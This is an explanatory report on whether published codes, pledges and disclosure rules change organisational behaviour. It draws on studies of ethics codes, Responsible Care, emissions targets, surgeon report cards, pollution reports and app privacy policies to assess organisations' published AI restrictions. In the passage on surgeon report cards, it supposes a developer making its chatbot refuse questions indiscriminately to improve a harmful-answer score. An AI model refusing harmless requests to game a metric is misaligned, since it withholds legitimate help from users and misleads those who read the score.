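| What the studies measured | Average effect size | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' judgements of what is ethical | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.37 | 11 |
| What individuals said they would do | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.55 | 5 |
| Individuals' behaviour | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 8 |
| Companies' behaviour | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.31 | 10 |

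These effects are small. An effect size of 0.20 means that the average person at a company with a code behaves more ethically than about 58% of people at companies without one, compared with 50% if codes made no difference.

The underlying data are also weak. In 86.5% of the studies, the outcome was something people reported about themselves or their companies, and only about 5% used official records. Nearly three-quarters of the studies compared groups that had not been randomly assigned, so selection could explain part of the difference between them.

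In the few studies that assigned codes at random, the average effect on judgements was 0.49 across three results, much larger than in the other studies. The average effect on behaviour was 0.12, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.36. Reading a code may therefore change what people call wrong without much changing what they do, although three results are too few to be sure of either average.

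Schell-Busey also looked at enforcement. In studies that recorded only whether a company enforced its code, the effects were positive but could have been due to chance. Only two studies used a scale of how strongly people agreed that their company enforced its code. Across those two, stronger agreement was associated with better company behaviour, but the correlation was 0.14, which means that perceived enforcement accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour.

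Kish-Gephart and colleagues separated the effect of having a code from the effect of enforcing it in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), a meta-analysis of more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. Merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but people made fewer of them where the company enforced its code.

The two analyses may differ because they pooled different research. Schell-Busey took studies of corporate misconduct and compared groups with and without a code, one outcome at a time. Kish-Gephart and colleagues drew on several fields and also examined people's characters, the moral issue at stake and other features of the workplace. A company with a code often also has ethics training and managers who care about ethics, so a simple comparison mixes the effects of these with the effect of the code.

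Codes had also become more common. Kaptein and Schwartz cite a 2004 count in which 52.5% of the world's 200 largest companies had a code, and a KPMG survey four years later put the share at 87%. Once nearly every large company has a code, having one reveals little about how a company behaves. The same could become true of AI policies as more organisations publish them.

Both meta-analyses offer some evidence that enforcement matters, but neither settles how much. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study of how people respond to enforcement, notes that the meta-analytic finding rests on a limited number of studies.

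### What distinguishes the codes that work

Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, surveyed 2,390 people at American organisations with more than 200 employees to find out what makes a code effective besides its text. He asked how often in the past year they had seen, or known first-hand of, various kinds of misconduct, such as misleading customers or sexual harassment. He then added features of the code to a statistical model one at a time to see how much each helped explain differences in the answers.

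| Feature added to the model | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|
| The organisation has a code | 1.9 percentage points |
| How often it communicates about the code | 2.7 |
| How clear, accessible and useful that communication is | 10.9 |
| How many issues the code covers | 1.7 |
| How well senior and local managers uphold it | 13.2 |

The existence of a code explained very little. Clear communication and managers' conduct explained much more, and local managers mattered more than senior ones. The exact split depends on the order in which Kaptein added the features. The number of issues a code covered explained 10.5 points instead of 1.7 when he added it straight after the existence of a code, because employees who rated the communication highly also tended to report a broader code.

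The result for managers is partly circular. Employees rated whether their managers were good role models and "would never authorize unethical or illegal conduct". An employee who had seen a manager mislead a customer would presumably give a low score, so the misconduct may have caused the rating. To separate the rating from the misconduct, a researcher would need a measure of misconduct that didn't come from the same people.

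After Kaptein accounted for all the other features, employees at organisations with a code reported slightly more misconduct than those at organisations without one. A code may teach people to recognise misconduct they would otherwise have missed, or organisations with more problems may be more likely to write one. Either way, a survey of observed breaches can make a useful rule look harmful. Similarly, a newsroom that trains its staff to spot AI text may report more of it afterwards.

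Erwin (2011) compared the quality of companies' codes with where the companies placed in corporate responsibility rankings. He found that companies with good codes were more often near the top. But the people who compile these rankings may also read the codes and reward companies for writing them well.

A randomised experiment avoids many of these problems. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports one with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers asked them to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. Half were told only that the company had strong ethical standards, and the other half read a short version of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations,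 most of them based on real dilemmas.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 cases. In one case, participants chose between taking confidential data home on a personal hard drive and staying late at the office. In each group, 84% of professionals chose to stay late.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In another case, about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had read the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 50% of those who had not. The gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of cases they had tested. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested only what the code added to that message. Participants also had nothing to gain or lose from their answers, and a developer who would refuse an order in a questionnaire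 might still carry it out to keep a job.

News of a real scandal may have had more influence than a list of principles. One case resembled the Volkswagen affair, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal, and none said they would write such software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to. This was not a randomised comparison, so the students who mentioned Volkswagen may simply have been more interested in ethics. But knowing what happened to a company that got caught could plausibly deter people.

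### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, is the closest long-running test of a public pledge. The American trade association for chemical makers, now the American Chemistry Council, launched it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association hoped to improve the industry's reputation, and it required every member to adopt principles and six codes of practice. For more than a decade, members did not need independent certification that they followed the codes.

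Members did not always keep even the simple parts of the pledge, such as their promise to make their environmental, health and safety policies public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, called 192 plants owned by members in 1992 and asked nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered all nine questions, so about one in ten of the plants called gave full answers. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the campaign group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the information.

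The results for pollution were worse. Economists compared 3,278 American plants between 1988 and 2001, before Responsible Care required outside certification. They weighted each plant's pollution by toxicity and estimated that joining the programme raised it by 15.9% relative to comparable plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members' pollution may still have fallen, but the gap equals three to four years of that decline.

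Dirtier companies may have been keener to join, which would be a selection effect. To guard against this, the economists used the fact that some companies had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. The pledge covered these companies because they were already members, so their participation is less likely to reflect their plans for pollution. The estimate is valid only if early membership had no other connection with later pollution, which nobody can fully check.

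Why a pledge to pollute less would lead to more pollution is unclear. One possibility is that neighbours and regulators believed the promise members had made, and so put less pressure on their plants to improve.

Accidents followed a different pattern. Li and colleagues cite research that found members had fewer workplace accidents than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. Their own similar analysis of 1995 to 2010 found no significant reduction, so the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or other plants may have caught up. A company has its own reasons to prevent explosions, which can destroy its plant and kill its staff, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. In the formula from the first section, the gain (g) from neglecting safety is therefore smaller than the gain from polluting, which makes a safety pledge easier to keep.

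### What outside certification added

In 2005, the association began requiring all members to get independent certification by the end of 2007 and to renew it every three years. This added outside verification to a pledge that members had already published, and researchers could compare members' plants with other plants before and after the change.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied how certification under a voluntary programme affected emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. On average, certification had no discernible effect, and this held under several statistical assumptions. Li and colleagues studied accidents at 1,460 plants over almost the same period. They also found no significant effect, whether they counted all accidents, only fatal ones, or only those that involved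 a breach of the programme's rules or of process safety codes.

Li and colleagues nevertheless suggested that certification could help where a programme was failing. They based this on a 2013 draft of the emissions study, which they cited as finding that certified plants had cut pollution. The published version found no such effect, so their suggestion has lost its main support.

These results suggest that an audit does not necessarily make a promise binding. In the example in the first section, an outside audit raised the chance of exposure enough to change the company's decision. But the Responsible Care certifiers examined management practices, so a plant could have a written plan, trained staff and complete records and still emit as much as before. This kind of certification makes people more likely to notice a missing procedure, but it may not make them more likely to notice an increase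 in pollution.

Certification may also have had little effect because the law already required most of what members had promised. Li and colleagues report that, by 2002, the association recognised that American regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements. An average effect that researchers cannot distinguish from zero could also hide improvements at some plants.

Certification seems to have worked better under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which certified plants improved their environmental performance. Companies generally choose whether to seek this certificate, unlike the members of Responsible Care in 2005, so those that expect to improve may be the ones that apply.

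Studies of other voluntary programmes also conflict. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Li and colleagues list several studies that found it reduced pollution and others that found it didn't. They also cite a study that found ski resorts in the Sustainable Slopes Program, an environmental scheme, performed no better than resorts outside it.

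### Emissions targets that disappeared

A target with a number and a date should be easier to check than a promise to manage pollution well. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and had reported their targets to CDP, which collects companies' climate disclosures. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

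| Outcome | Companies | Share of all 1,041 | Share of the 721 that reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% | 87.8% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Reported no outcome | 320 | 30.7% | Not counted |

Of all the companies that had set a target, 61% are known to have met it. The rate rises to 88% if the 320 companies that stopped mentioning their targets are left out, as they would be in a review of only the results published in 2021.

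Not all of the 320 had failed. Some had replaced their target with a more ambitious one for a later year. As a group, the 320 had cut emissions by about as much as the companies that succeeded, but they had been more likely to fall behind in earlier years. The pandemic can't explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

Jiang and colleagues could work out the results for the missing companies that had set an absolute target, meaning a cut in total emissions rather than in emissions per unit of output. Of these companies, 63% would have missed their target. If that rate applied to all 320 missing companies, about 200 would have failed, and the overall success rate would be about 72%. More than two-thirds of all failures would be missing from the record.

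The 88 companies that missed their targets seldom drew attention to it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of them, and only 26 acknowledged the shortfall. None of the 88 issued a press release about it, while 12 of the successful companies announced their success. The media covered only three of the failures, all of which the companies had already admitted.

Companies that missed their targets faced no general penalty. Their share prices did not react significantly when the results came out. Their media sentiment and environmental ratings did not fall significantly compared with those of companies that met their targets, and their shareholders did not submit significantly more environmental proposals. The researchers checked whether people had excused the failures because the targets were ambitious or because of the pandemic, but neither explanation fitted. The one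 exception was a lower environmental score from MSCI, a rating firm, for companies that missed an unambitious target.

After companies announced their 2020 targets, however, their media coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings rose, though their share prices did not react. A company could therefore gain from announcing a target even if it later missed it. In the formula from the first section, L was close to zero for most of these companies, so even the certainty of being found out would not have given them a reason to meet their targets.

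Bad publicity may have hurt a few companies. After news articles mentioned their missed targets in the headline, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2% over about two weeks, relative to what market movements would predict. Both companies also received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases prove little, since other news could have moved the shares. But if the publicity did hurt them, companies were penalised for being honest about missing their targets, while those that quietly dropped theirs were not.

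The study does not show whether setting a target reduced emissions, because it compares companies that met their targets with companies that didn't, and includes none that never set one. Some companies may have met targets they would have reached anyway.

### What carries over to AI restrictions

Most AI restrictions are narrower than the codes in these studies. Kaptein and Schwartz define a business code as covering several issues, which excludes, for example, a rule only about private use of the company's internet. A ban on AI-written articles is more like that internet rule. It is easier to remember than a long code, and staff are less likely to break it without realising. Specific AI rules may therefore work better than the weak results for general codes suggest.

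In the randomised trial at the machine learning conference ICML, the effect of banning signs of AI in reviews works out at roughly 0.3 on the scale that Schell-Busey used. That is larger than her average of 0.2 for individuals' behaviour, and it was measured from the text of the reviews instead of self-reports. But ICML backed its ban with reminders and penalties, so the result is as much evidence for enforcement as for narrow rules.

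Kaptein's findings on communication and local managers probably apply to newsrooms, law firms and police forces, where a rule binds staff and a supervisor sees their work. Where most staff don't know of any AI policy, as at the software organisation described earlier, better communication would be an obvious first step. His findings are less relevant to frontier safety frameworks, because the executives who would enforce a limit already know what it requires and have the strongest reason to relax it.

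Responsible Care is more like the joint commitments AI developers made at the White House and in Seoul than like one newspaper's ban. Chemical companies and AI developers both made shared promises when the public was alarmed about their industry, and a company could get credit for signing whether or not it did much afterwards. The chemical industry's certification results are also relevant to plans to audit AI developers. Like the outside reviews Anthropic has promised, the certification checked procedures rather than results, and emissions did not discernibly change.

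Researchers could discover this about chemical plants because the plants report their toxic releases by law. There is no comparable record of AI use, so if an outside body began certifying companies' AI policies, nobody could repeat the study of 821 plants to see whether certified companies used AI differently, except in fields such as publishing, where the output is public.

A company can try hard and still miss an emissions target because its business grew or its electricity supplier was slow to change. An organisation that has banned AI-written text only has to avoid using it, so the public may judge a breach more harshly. Readers can also notice a chatbot's prose, whereas they can't see carbon dioxide, so a newspaper probably has more to lose than FedEx did. When a use of AI leaves no public trace, the organisation's position is much closer to that of the companies whose failures nobody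 reported.

Promises about AI can also vanish unnoticed, and the problem may be worse than it is for emissions targets. Jiang and colleagues could identify the 320 missing companies only because CDP had kept a record of the original targets. Few people keep such a record of AI policies, and most of these policies have no end date, so outsiders never have a day on which to expect a result. Lu, Kim and Jiang suggest in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, an earlier summary of their research, that companies could set dates in advance for announcing their emissions results, as they already do for earnings. An organisation with an open-ended AI ban could promise to report every January on whether it had kept to the ban, so that outsiders would at least notice if a report was missing.

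## When has public disclosure changed behaviour in other industries?

Many disclosure laws require firms to publish results, such as how often they broke a safety rule, how many workers were hurt or how much they polluted. A published AI restriction is only a rule, and readers have to find out for themselves whether the organisation follows it. An organisation could voluntarily do what these laws require by reporting every year on whether it had kept to its restriction.

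Publishing results directly raises the chance that a breach becomes public (p in the formula from the first section), whereas publishing a rule mainly helps people recognise a breach once somebody has found it. A disclosure law can therefore succeed where a published AI restriction would fail.

### Water, mines and workplace safety

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report that lists any contaminants in the water and any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail the report, while smaller ones can print it in a newspaper or, if they are very small, offer it on request. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They found that suppliers who had to mail their reports cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more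 serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Large suppliers had each broken a rule about once every two years before the law, and this fell to about once every three years or less often.

Customers could do little with the report because they couldn't switch suppliers, and households drink so little of the water they use that buying bottled water would hardly affect the supplier's income. But they could complain to local politicians, and Bennear and Olmstead thought suppliers probably feared this. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from writing the reports, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state.

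Both economists later helped to write a national study that points the other way. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) compared changes in violations between 1990 and 2001 at suppliers that had to publish and at matched suppliers that did not. Health violations fell by about 33%, and the improvement lasted for at least four years. Mailing the report as well as publishing it made little clear difference. Suppliers responded about equally whatever the income, race or politics of their customers, which would be surprising if complaints had driven the change. Baker and colleagues now think that measuring and reporting probably prompted suppliers to improve their processes, though they had no data on those processes.

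If they are right, an organisation might gain as much from keeping an internal record of its AI use as from publishing one. But managers may also dislike admitting a violation to customers of any kind, which would fit the same results.

Suppliers test their own water, so some of the fall could come from testing at convenient times, as some suppliers had done in earlier research. Baker and colleagues could not check for this because they would have had to collect paper records for more than 46,000 suppliers. They did rule out the possibility that suppliers were killing more bacteria by adding too much disinfectant. Adding more disinfectant creates chemicals that may cause cancer, and violations of the limits on those chemicals did not rise.

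Mining is a different kind of test because the information was already public. American mines report their safety records to a federal agency, which posts them online. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has also required mine owners listed on the stock market to include injuries and safety citations in their financial reports, and to tell investors separately whenever an inspector finds an imminent danger. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to report to investors. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%.

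The new readers were investors, who could sell their shares. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company told investors about an imminent danger as when the warning appeared only on the agency's website. The typical share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. The fall in citations is harder to dismiss than the fall in injuries, because government inspectors issue citations, while companies report their own injuries and might have hidden some.

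This suggests that where an organisation publishes something can matter as much as whether it publishes it at all. Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold on AI research in a securities filing, where investors were likely to see it. Most AI restrictions appear on policy pages that few people open.

The largest effect on firms' behaviour comes from publicity about other firms. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when a penalty exceeded about $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A factory fined $41,000 probably has a similar safety record to one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If neighbouring factories improve more after the first fine than after the second,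 the publicity is probably the reason.

After OSHA issued a press release about one firm, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other firms in the same industry within about five kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. Smaller effects extended up to 50 kilometres away, and fewer workers were injured. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

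Buyers sometimes reacted to the publicity. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release named it. But workers seem to have mattered more than buyers. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that firms improved only where unions were strong.

Johnson's result is encouraging for people who expose breaches of AI rules, because a scandal at one newspaper may make others more careful even if the first changes nothing. Studies that look only at the organisation that got caught would miss this effect. But OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found and that carried large fines. The water and mining laws also added publicity to limits that governments already enforced. None of the three studies shows what happens when an organisation publishes a voluntary rule and nobody checks whether it complies.

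### The dispute over restaurant grades

Hygiene grades in restaurant windows were for years the standard example of successful disclosure. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving every restaurant it inspected a card with a grade of A, B or C, and most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card.

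Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% when restaurants displayed hygiene grades at the door. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had previously made no difference to revenue. The paper also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Customers saw the grade before they had committed to a restaurant.

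The hospital result mattered most. Scores could have risen without any kitchen becoming cleaner, because inspectors might have become more generous once a low score could drive customers away. The fall in illness seemed to rule this out. Nearly 30 places around the world went on to adopt restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

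While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, Ho and colleagues found that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. They wondered why the fall in Los Angeles had been so clear. They first reproduced the original result using data from the same source, then extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law.

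The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which hit the south of the state in the years before the grades. The main cause seems to have been contamination at a large egg ranch. The original study covered 1995 to 1999, so its data included much of the recovery but not the earlier rise. Neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, recovered in the same way.

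| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which was largely unaffected by the outbreak. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found an "effect" about the same size as the one for Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

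They also found a flaw in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, because cleaner restaurants shouldn't affect them. The full calculation is a difference-in-differences done twice:

effect = (change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

The original model let the two kinds of illness follow separate trends in Los Angeles but assumed a single trend elsewhere. Foodborne illness was actually falling everywhere, while other digestive illness was rising. The table shows how much this assumption affects the results when southern California is the comparison. The figures are changes in the logarithm of hospital admissions, so −0.20 is a fall of about 18%.

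| | Single trend elsewhere | Separate trends |
|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness, Los Angeles | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Foodborne illness, southern California | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive illness, Los Angeles | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Other digestive illness, southern California | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Estimated effect of grades (from unrounded figures) | −0.28 | 0.02 |

With separate trends, the apparent effect disappears. When the comparison is the rest of California, as in the original study, the same correction shrinks the estimate by more than a third but leaves some effect. The remaining effect becomes too small to distinguish from zero once the data include campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

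In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They accept that the fall was not significantly different from that in the rest of southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none that were significant. The recovery had also begun before 1998. That year, salmonella fell by 41% in Orange County and 20% in Los Angeles, and it would be odd for the grades to help a neighbouring county twice as much as the one that introduced them.

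Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so those findings still stand. Without the hospital result, though, it is much less clear that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project, which publishes case studies of disclosure laws, describes evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and cites Ho's finding of grade inflation in San Diego. The television report might also have prompted restaurant owners to clean up, even without grade cards. The grades probably changed where people ate, but nobody has shown convincingly that they reduced illness.

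### Better figures without better conduct

A firm that must publish a figure can improve the figure without improving its conduct. Heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania seem to have done this in the early 1990s, when both states began publishing death rates after bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons who had examined a patient knew more than the states' data recorded, so they could improve their rates by turning away patients who were sicker than the data showed.

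Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 1% risk of dying and ten with a 20% risk. On average, 2.9 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the expected death rate falls from 2.9% to 1%, even though the surgeon is no more skilled. The surgeon looks better to the extent that the state's risk adjustment fails to account for the difference between the two groups.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (*Is More Information Better?*, 2003) tested for this with records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. Earlier studies had followed only patients who had surgery, and most had concluded that the report cards greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, including those no surgeon would accept, and compared the two states with the rest of the country.

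After report cards on heart surgery were published, the number of bypass operations rose, but only for healthier patients. The share of sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had surgery, as the earlier studies had, death rates appeared to fall. In a survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

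Report cards did help in one way, by sending more of the sickest heart attack patients to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

An AI developer that had to publish how often its chatbot gave harmful answers could likewise improve its score by making the chatbot refuse questions indiscriminately. The McGill University audit of chatbots did not penalise such refusals. An outside tester could detect them by also sending harmless questions, as the study by Dranove and colleagues included patients who never had surgery.

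Firms can also report wrong figures. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals each year to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these reports with readings from government air monitors. Factories had reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls.

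They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many large sets of numbers, the share that begin with the digit d is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In many sets of real data, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and only about 5% with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who make up numbers often fail to reproduce it. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit the pattern, which suggests that some factories were reporting inaccurate estimates.

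Later studies are more reassuring. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that the lead figures became more reliable. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) found that the first digits of total releases at 7,684 sites in areas with a history of flood disasters fitted the expected pattern, and concluded that there was no widespread manipulation. But the digits would still fit if every factory reported exactly half its true releases, so the test can't detect every kind of error.

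The problem persists. The US Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged to ProPublica (2025) a "discrepancy" between the emissions companies report and air-monitoring data. *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors* (Reilly, 2025) reports that the agency had posted the schedule for its part-time monitors online, and that its internal watchdog warned companies could game the monitors by adjusting their emissions to match it.

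The research on the chemical industry's Responsible Care pledge relied on factories' own reports of toxic releases, so errors in those reports could affect its findings too. Published figures on organisations' AI use would probably have the same problem, because few of them could be checked against even an imperfect independent measurement.

### Privacy policies and what apps send

Privacy policies are the closest parallel to the limits organisations publish on their own use of AI. In a privacy policy, a company states how it will treat people's data and often promises not to collect or share certain kinds. Researchers can check whether an app follows its policy by examining the data that leaves the phone.

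Researchers usually start by using a program to list which data the policy says the company collects and who receives it. They then run the app on a phone or headset and record its internet traffic. Each piece of data that leaves the device counts as a flow, made up of the app, the type of data and the destination. The researchers compare every flow with the list. If a weather app sends the phone's location to an advertising company, for example, the policy should mention both the location and the advertiser.

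*AVP-Inspect* (2026), a study of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, separates three kinds of mismatch between an app's policy and how the app handles data. The policy may omit the data, deny that the app collects it, or name the wrong recipient. In the third case, the policy usually names only the app's developer when the data goes to another company.

Rates vary widely between studies. *Do Privacy Policies Match with the Logs?* (Chen, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that used the PoliCheck tool on 13,796 Android apps. *OVRseen* (2021) tested virtual-reality apps, and *ROI* (2022) checked whether Android apps named everyone who received personal data. The newest large study, *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), tested apps from Spain's Google Play store.

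| Study | Apps compared with their policies | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| PoliCheck | 13,796 | Up to 42.4% of apps misstated or left out a data flow |
| *OVRseen* | 93 that sent data | 68% of data flows; 82 apps had at least one |
| *ROI* | 2,155 | 61% of apps named no recipient; 22% named them all |
| Moran and colleagues | 2,187 | 22.5% of apps had an undeclared practice |
| *AVP-Inspect* | 212 | 38% of apps had a flow with the wrong recipient |

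The studies measure different things, so the table doesn't show that apps have become more honest. An app with 20 data flows passes the strictest test only if its policy covers all 20, whereas a study that counts broad categories of data will find fewer mismatches. All the studies may also miss some flows, because an app may send certain data only when someone uses a feature the researchers didn't try.

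The language model that Moran and colleagues used to read the policies can also make mistakes. It scored between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect, on policies that experts had already labelled. If it misses a sentence that mentions location data, it will wrongly record an undeclared practice. These errors could account for some of the 22.5%, but probably not for the gap between apps with a Spanish policy (37.6%) and those with an English one (13.3%).

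Apps from public bodies mostly had Spanish policies, and the mismatches were especially common among them. A public body has less reason than an advertising-funded company to hide what it collects. Many of the undeclared flows were technical data about the device, which apps often sent through other companies' ready-made code and cloud services. *OVRseen* similarly notes that developers may not know exactly what such code collects. American law-enforcement agencies had the same problem when they didn't know which facial recognition systems their staff used. A company that bans an AI use could unknowingly break its own rule if a software supplier adds an AI feature in an update.

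These mismatch rates include omissions from policies, so they are not rates of broken promises. An omission misleads users and may be illegal, but it breaks no specific promise. The equivalent of breaking an AI ban is collecting data that the policy says the app does not collect. *AVP-Inspect* found such cases, most often involving data about app use and location. These cases must be a subset of the mismatches.

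Chen and colleagues report a much worse result, with only 0.4% of 1,000 apps having policies fully consistent with the data they logged. But they compared policies with the technical logs that apps write on the phone, and some of those logs may never leave the phone. Only 28.5% of the apps had a policy that mentioned logging, so most could not have counted as fully consistent.

App stores have tried to simplify privacy policies with short labels that list what data an app collects. Khatun (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, compared the labels and policies of 6,051 Android apps and found that they often disagreed, especially about sharing data with others. When a label and policy conflict, at least one must be wrong or incomplete, so users who read only the label may be no better informed.

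This evidence shows that many companies publish statements about their own conduct without making sure they are accurate, even though the law requires the statements and regulators can punish false ones. Most AI restrictions have no such law behind them. The evidence does not show whether publishing a privacy policy changes what an app does.

### What disclosure needs in order to work

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil wrote an influential account of when disclosure works. As Ho and colleagues summarise it, the information should be simple and relevant when people make a decision. Their model case was restaurant grading, and they relied on the Los Angeles evidence, so the account has lost some of its support. The water reports don't fit it well. They arrive once a year and customers can't choose their supplier, yet violations fell by about a third. Simplicity and timing probably help,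 but disclosure can sometimes work without them.

Organisations can easily write simple AI restrictions. "We do not publish AI-written articles" takes seconds to read, whereas Chen and colleagues cite an average reading time of about 12 minutes for a privacy policy. A promise of "meaningful human oversight" is just as short but much less clear, because readers can't tell what would break it.

A bigger problem is that people often don't see a disclosure in time to use it. A restaurant's grade hangs on its door, but a newspaper's AI policy is rarely on the same page as the article. The Financial Times put its note about Ricardo Hausmann's column at the top, where readers could use it to decide how far to trust him. Few organisations do this before someone complains. A company buying AI services could similarly ask for the supplier's restrictions before it signs the contract, while it can still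 choose another supplier.

Readers must also be able to act on what they learn. Diners can eat elsewhere, investors can sell their shares, and a newspaper's subscribers can cancel. A city's residents can't choose another police force, so they depend on the city to act. San Francisco did not act when its police reported illegal facial recognition searches. Johnson's findings suggest that staff may be the most useful readers if they have a strong union. Staff at the magazine *Current Affairs* have one, and the magazine put its AI limits in a union contract, but most software companies don't have a strong union.

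Disclosure improves an organisation's conduct only if improving is easier than escaping the pressure in some other way. Restaurants could clean their kitchens or hope for a more lenient inspector, and surgeons could operate better or turn away the sickest patients. An organisation that wrote its own limit on AI often has an even easier way out, because it can rewrite the limit. A water supplier cannot respond to a bad report by raising the legal limit for bacteria.

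## Does a published restriction work better when the law can enforce it?

The law can enforce a limit on AI use that an organisation sets for itself. Consumer law lets regulators treat a broken public promise as deception, even if the organisation had no duty to make the promise. Some newer AI laws go further and require companies to write their own safety rules and follow them.

### Broken promises as deception

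The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has enforced the promises in companies' privacy policies since the late 1990s. It treats a statement as deceptive if the statement is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. A promise not to share customers' data can easily meet that definition if the company then shares the data.

In one FTC case, Everalbum had told users of its photo app, Ever, that it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, the company had switched it on automatically for users in most of the United States, who couldn't turn it off. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the face data and any algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

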